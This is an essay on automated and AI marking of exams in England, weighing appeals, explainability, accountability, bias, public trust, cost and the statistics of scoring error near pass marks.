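One reason Ofqual's chief regulator gives in *Ofqual boss* (Bauckham, 2026) is that students must be able to challenge their scores, which becomes much harder when nobody can explain how a machine arrived at them. But an appeal against a human score does not depend on knowing how the examiner reached it. Another person reads the answer and decides whether the score was wrong, and a person could do the same for a machine's score.

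If a machine scored the exams, the test for an error would have to change. Reviewers in England leave a score alone if an examiner could reasonably have given it, but a machine exercises no academic judgement for them to assess. They could ask whether some examiner might have given the same score, which would leave many doubtful scores in place. Or they could score the answer afresh, which would change far more results and cost more. Either rule could work, but students would need to know which one applied before they sat the exam.

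Universities also have a legal interest in who or what marks students' work. A 2004 English law bars the ombudsman for student complaints from reviewing matters of academic judgement, which protects a lecturer's grade from outside challenge. It is far from clear that a grade chosen by a chatbot would have that protection.

Williamson describes one objection to the demand for explanation as the "double standard". Zerilli and colleagues argue that human decisions are opaque too, so critics hold AI to an unrealistically high standard. Two raters can give the same essay different scores, and neither may be able to say exactly why. Williamson contrasts this with the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure's reply that the comparison wrongly treats people as isolated minds. Courts, for example, have procedures that limit the effect of one judge's bias. Exam boards likewise train examiners, give them a common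 rubric, mix pre-scored answers in with the ones they mark, and allow reviews.

Maclure's reply shows that one examiner's opacity does not excuse a machine's, but it doesn't show that boards must exclude machines from marking. A board can build the same kind of procedure around a machine, with planted pre-scored answers, monitoring and reviews. It can also change one sentence in an essay and see whether the score moves, which is hard to do with a person. The machine's disadvantage is that examiners who have taught the subject understand a common rubric, while a board has to find out by experiment how a neural network applies it.

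Ferrara and Qunbar propose a lower bar, which is to accept a score if a significant portion of the engine's features are explainable and relevant and the engine is at least as accurate as human raters. Williamson notes that nobody has settled what "significant" or "explainable" would mean. A board could instead use only engines that experts can interpret, and Williamson cites researchers who call it a myth that opaque models are always more accurate. However, interpretable engines count errors and compare vocabulary, so they might be worse at judging an argument.

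Bennett and Zhang favor keeping human raters for a different reason, because people understand what they read. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026), a short position statement, also gives weight to this. But Williamson, who co-wrote the statement, explains in her working paper that the established methods for validating scores require evidence that the scores support the use people make of them, not that a machine understands as people do. On that view, a machine's lack of understanding is a reason to expect certain failures and test for them, but does not by itself make its scores invalid.

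Accountability is a better reason for having a responsible organisation than for having a person read every answer. An exam board answers for its results whether an examiner or a machine produced them. A person who approves hundreds of machine scores an hour takes nominal responsibility for them but exercises very little judgement. The board needs to state in advance who can stop the machine, who can overrule it and who pays for rescoring when it fails. Those questions are easier to neglect when no examiner is involved, because an examiner is the obvious person to ask.

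Evidence on different groups of students shows that both machines and human examiners can be biased. A machine's bias affects everyone it scores, but a board can measure it by running the machine on thousands of essays. It cannot do the same with the examiners it hires under 73,000 contracts, many of them for a few weeks' work. Bias is therefore a strong reason to test a machine on the students it will score and to keep out any machine that nobody has tested, but it is not always a reason to prefer human examiners.

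Public trust is harder to test because it depends on people's beliefs as well as the quality of the scores. Bauckham describes exams as an implied social contract in which students accept a standard test on the promise that their results will have real value in education and employment. He adds that students currently expect trained examiners to judge their work. England changed its grading suddenly in 2020, when the pandemic closed exam halls and Ofqual used a statistical model to adjust teachers' grades. The government abandoned the results within days of protests. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) reports that students tend to be "vehemently opposed" when asked whether academics should use AI to score their work.

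The argument that students expect a human examiner is partly circular, because the expectation comes from always having had one. A board could change it by announcing a new system years ahead, so the argument works well only against a sudden switch. Students may also trust examiners partly because they don't know how unreliable marking can be. In one English qualification, the chance of getting the grade the senior examiner would have given was 0.52, and fewer students might insist on a human reader if they knew this.

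Losing examiners' expertise gets less attention than bias or trust, but it may be the hardest harm to reverse. Most English examiners are current or former teachers, and Williamson warns that they would take less knowledge of assessment back to their schools if boards stopped hiring them. Boards would also have fewer people to call on when a machine failed in midsummer. Paying teachers to score for practice would help, but that budget would be easy to cut.

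Automated scoring also depends on those examiners. An engine is trained on human scores from one period, and if people stop scoring, it will go on applying that period's standards to later students. Williamson points out that a school subject is supposed to change as teachers and examiners revise their view of what a good answer looks like. An engine trained on scores from 2026 could keep that year's view in place without anyone deciding to.

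### Human inconsistency, speed and cost

The case for machine scoring starts with the weaknesses of human scoring. Ofqual's glossary, which defines an assessor as a person, names inconsistent human scoring as a limit on reliability. The e-Assessment Association adds fatigue and drift. A machine doesn't tire, and Texas's engine was more accurate than a single trained rater on the state's own essays. If the same were true for GCSE English, keeping the examiner as sole scorer would lead to more wrong grades, though nobody would call them a failure of technology.

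Better average accuracy alone would not be enough, because any systematic difference between machine and human scores would recur in every exam hall. Williamson cites ETS guidance that differences between two human raters' scores mostly reflect individual quirks, while differences between machine and human scores may also be partly systematic.

Machine scoring could help students who wait from June to August for GCSE results. It would shorten the reading, though checks, appeals and setting grade boundaries would still take time. Human scoring can also go wrong. In July 2026, Schools Week reported that scoring problems at Pearson had delayed the results of England's national primary school tests from 7 July to 16 July.

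Running a model costs little, less than three cents an essay in the Estonian trial, but showing that its scores are sound is expensive. Williamson describes a 2024 study in which Casabianca and colleagues examined the evidence needed to use GPT-4 on a high-stakes writing test. They concluded that the scores were too weakly supported to report without a human rating or e-rater's score alongside them, and that a ready-made model might save a testing body less than it hoped once it had paid for the validation. Only exams with many entries would be likely to recover that expense.

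### Why the same error matters less in some uses

Suppose a machine scores essays out of 100, and its errors on individual essays have a standard deviation of 6 points. If the errors are independent, the error in the average score of a class of 30 has a standard deviation of only 6/√30, or about 1.1 points, because scores that are too high offset scores that are too low. A teacher can therefore use the average with some confidence to judge whether the class as a whole can structure an argument, even though several of the individual scores will be badly wrong.

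Averaging scores does not reduce a bias that affects every score. If the machine scores everyone 3 points too low, the class average and the national average are also 3 points too low. Random error shrinks as the group grows, so bias makes up more of the remaining error. For 200 students, the random error in the average falls to 0.4 points, while the bias is still 3.

Real errors usually lie between these extremes, because students in one class have something in common. They may all use a plan that the machine underrates. If any two students' errors have a correlation of 0.2, the formula for averaging several models also applies to averaging students:

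Variance of the average error = 36 × (1 + 29 × 0.2) / 30 = 8.2

The standard deviation is then 2.9 points instead of 1.1, and it would still be 2.7 for a class of 1,000. A school that compares two classes can cancel any bias they share by subtracting one average from the other. The bias will not cancel if one class has many more second-language writers, or if the company has updated the model between the two tests.

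For a certificate, the error in each student's score matters most. If the pass mark is 60 and the machine's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6, a student whose essay deserves 63 fails 31% of the time. If the machine also scores 3 points too low on average, that student fails half the time.

Rescoring the essays near the pass mark, as New Zealand does, only partly removes this risk. Suppose people rescore every essay that the unbiased machine puts within 6 points of the pass mark, and their score replaces the machine's. The 63-point essay then fails without a human reading only if the machine scores it below 54, which happens 7% of the time. People will read the essay about 62% of the time, but they make errors too. The student's overall chance of failing falls from 31% to 26% if their errors are as large as the machine's, and to 17% if they are half as large. The benefit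 therefore depends on how accurate the human raters are, which a rule requiring human rescoring does not guarantee.

A scoring error on an essay matters less when the essay is only part of the exam. If the essay counts for a fifth of the total, an error of 6 points on it changes the total by 1.2. Bennett and Zhang, whom Williamson cites, similarly argue that machine scoring needs much stronger evidence when the machine's score largely determines the result than when other questions carry most of the weight.

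Teachers can accept larger errors in formative work because they can correct them. In GCSE English, a student wrongly given a 3 instead of a 4 may lose a college place before anyone reviews the paper. Formative errors can still do harm if the teacher stops reading the drafts. If a machine then marks down second-language phrasing every week for a year, the students who write that way may come to believe that their ideas are poor.

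Because random errors average out over many scripts, a machine that is too inaccurate to grade one student could still be useful for checking examiners. Suppose the gaps between the machine's scores and examiners' scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, and one examiner is 3 points harsher than the others. Nobody could detect that difference on a single script, but over 100 scripts the standard error of the average gap falls to 0.8 points, and the difference becomes clear. A machine bias that is the same for every examiner does no harm here, because the board compares examiners with each other.

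The method depends on each examiner getting a similar mix of scripts. When human raters scored assignments from the three universities ten points apart, the machines scored them only about three points apart. If an exam machine compressed scores as much, an examiner who got scripts ten points better than average would look about seven points too generous, even if they scored every script perfectly. A board would need to allocate scripts at random or correct for the compression before questioning anyone's marking. The seeds that English boards already use avoid this problem because senior examiners have agreed a score for each one in advance.
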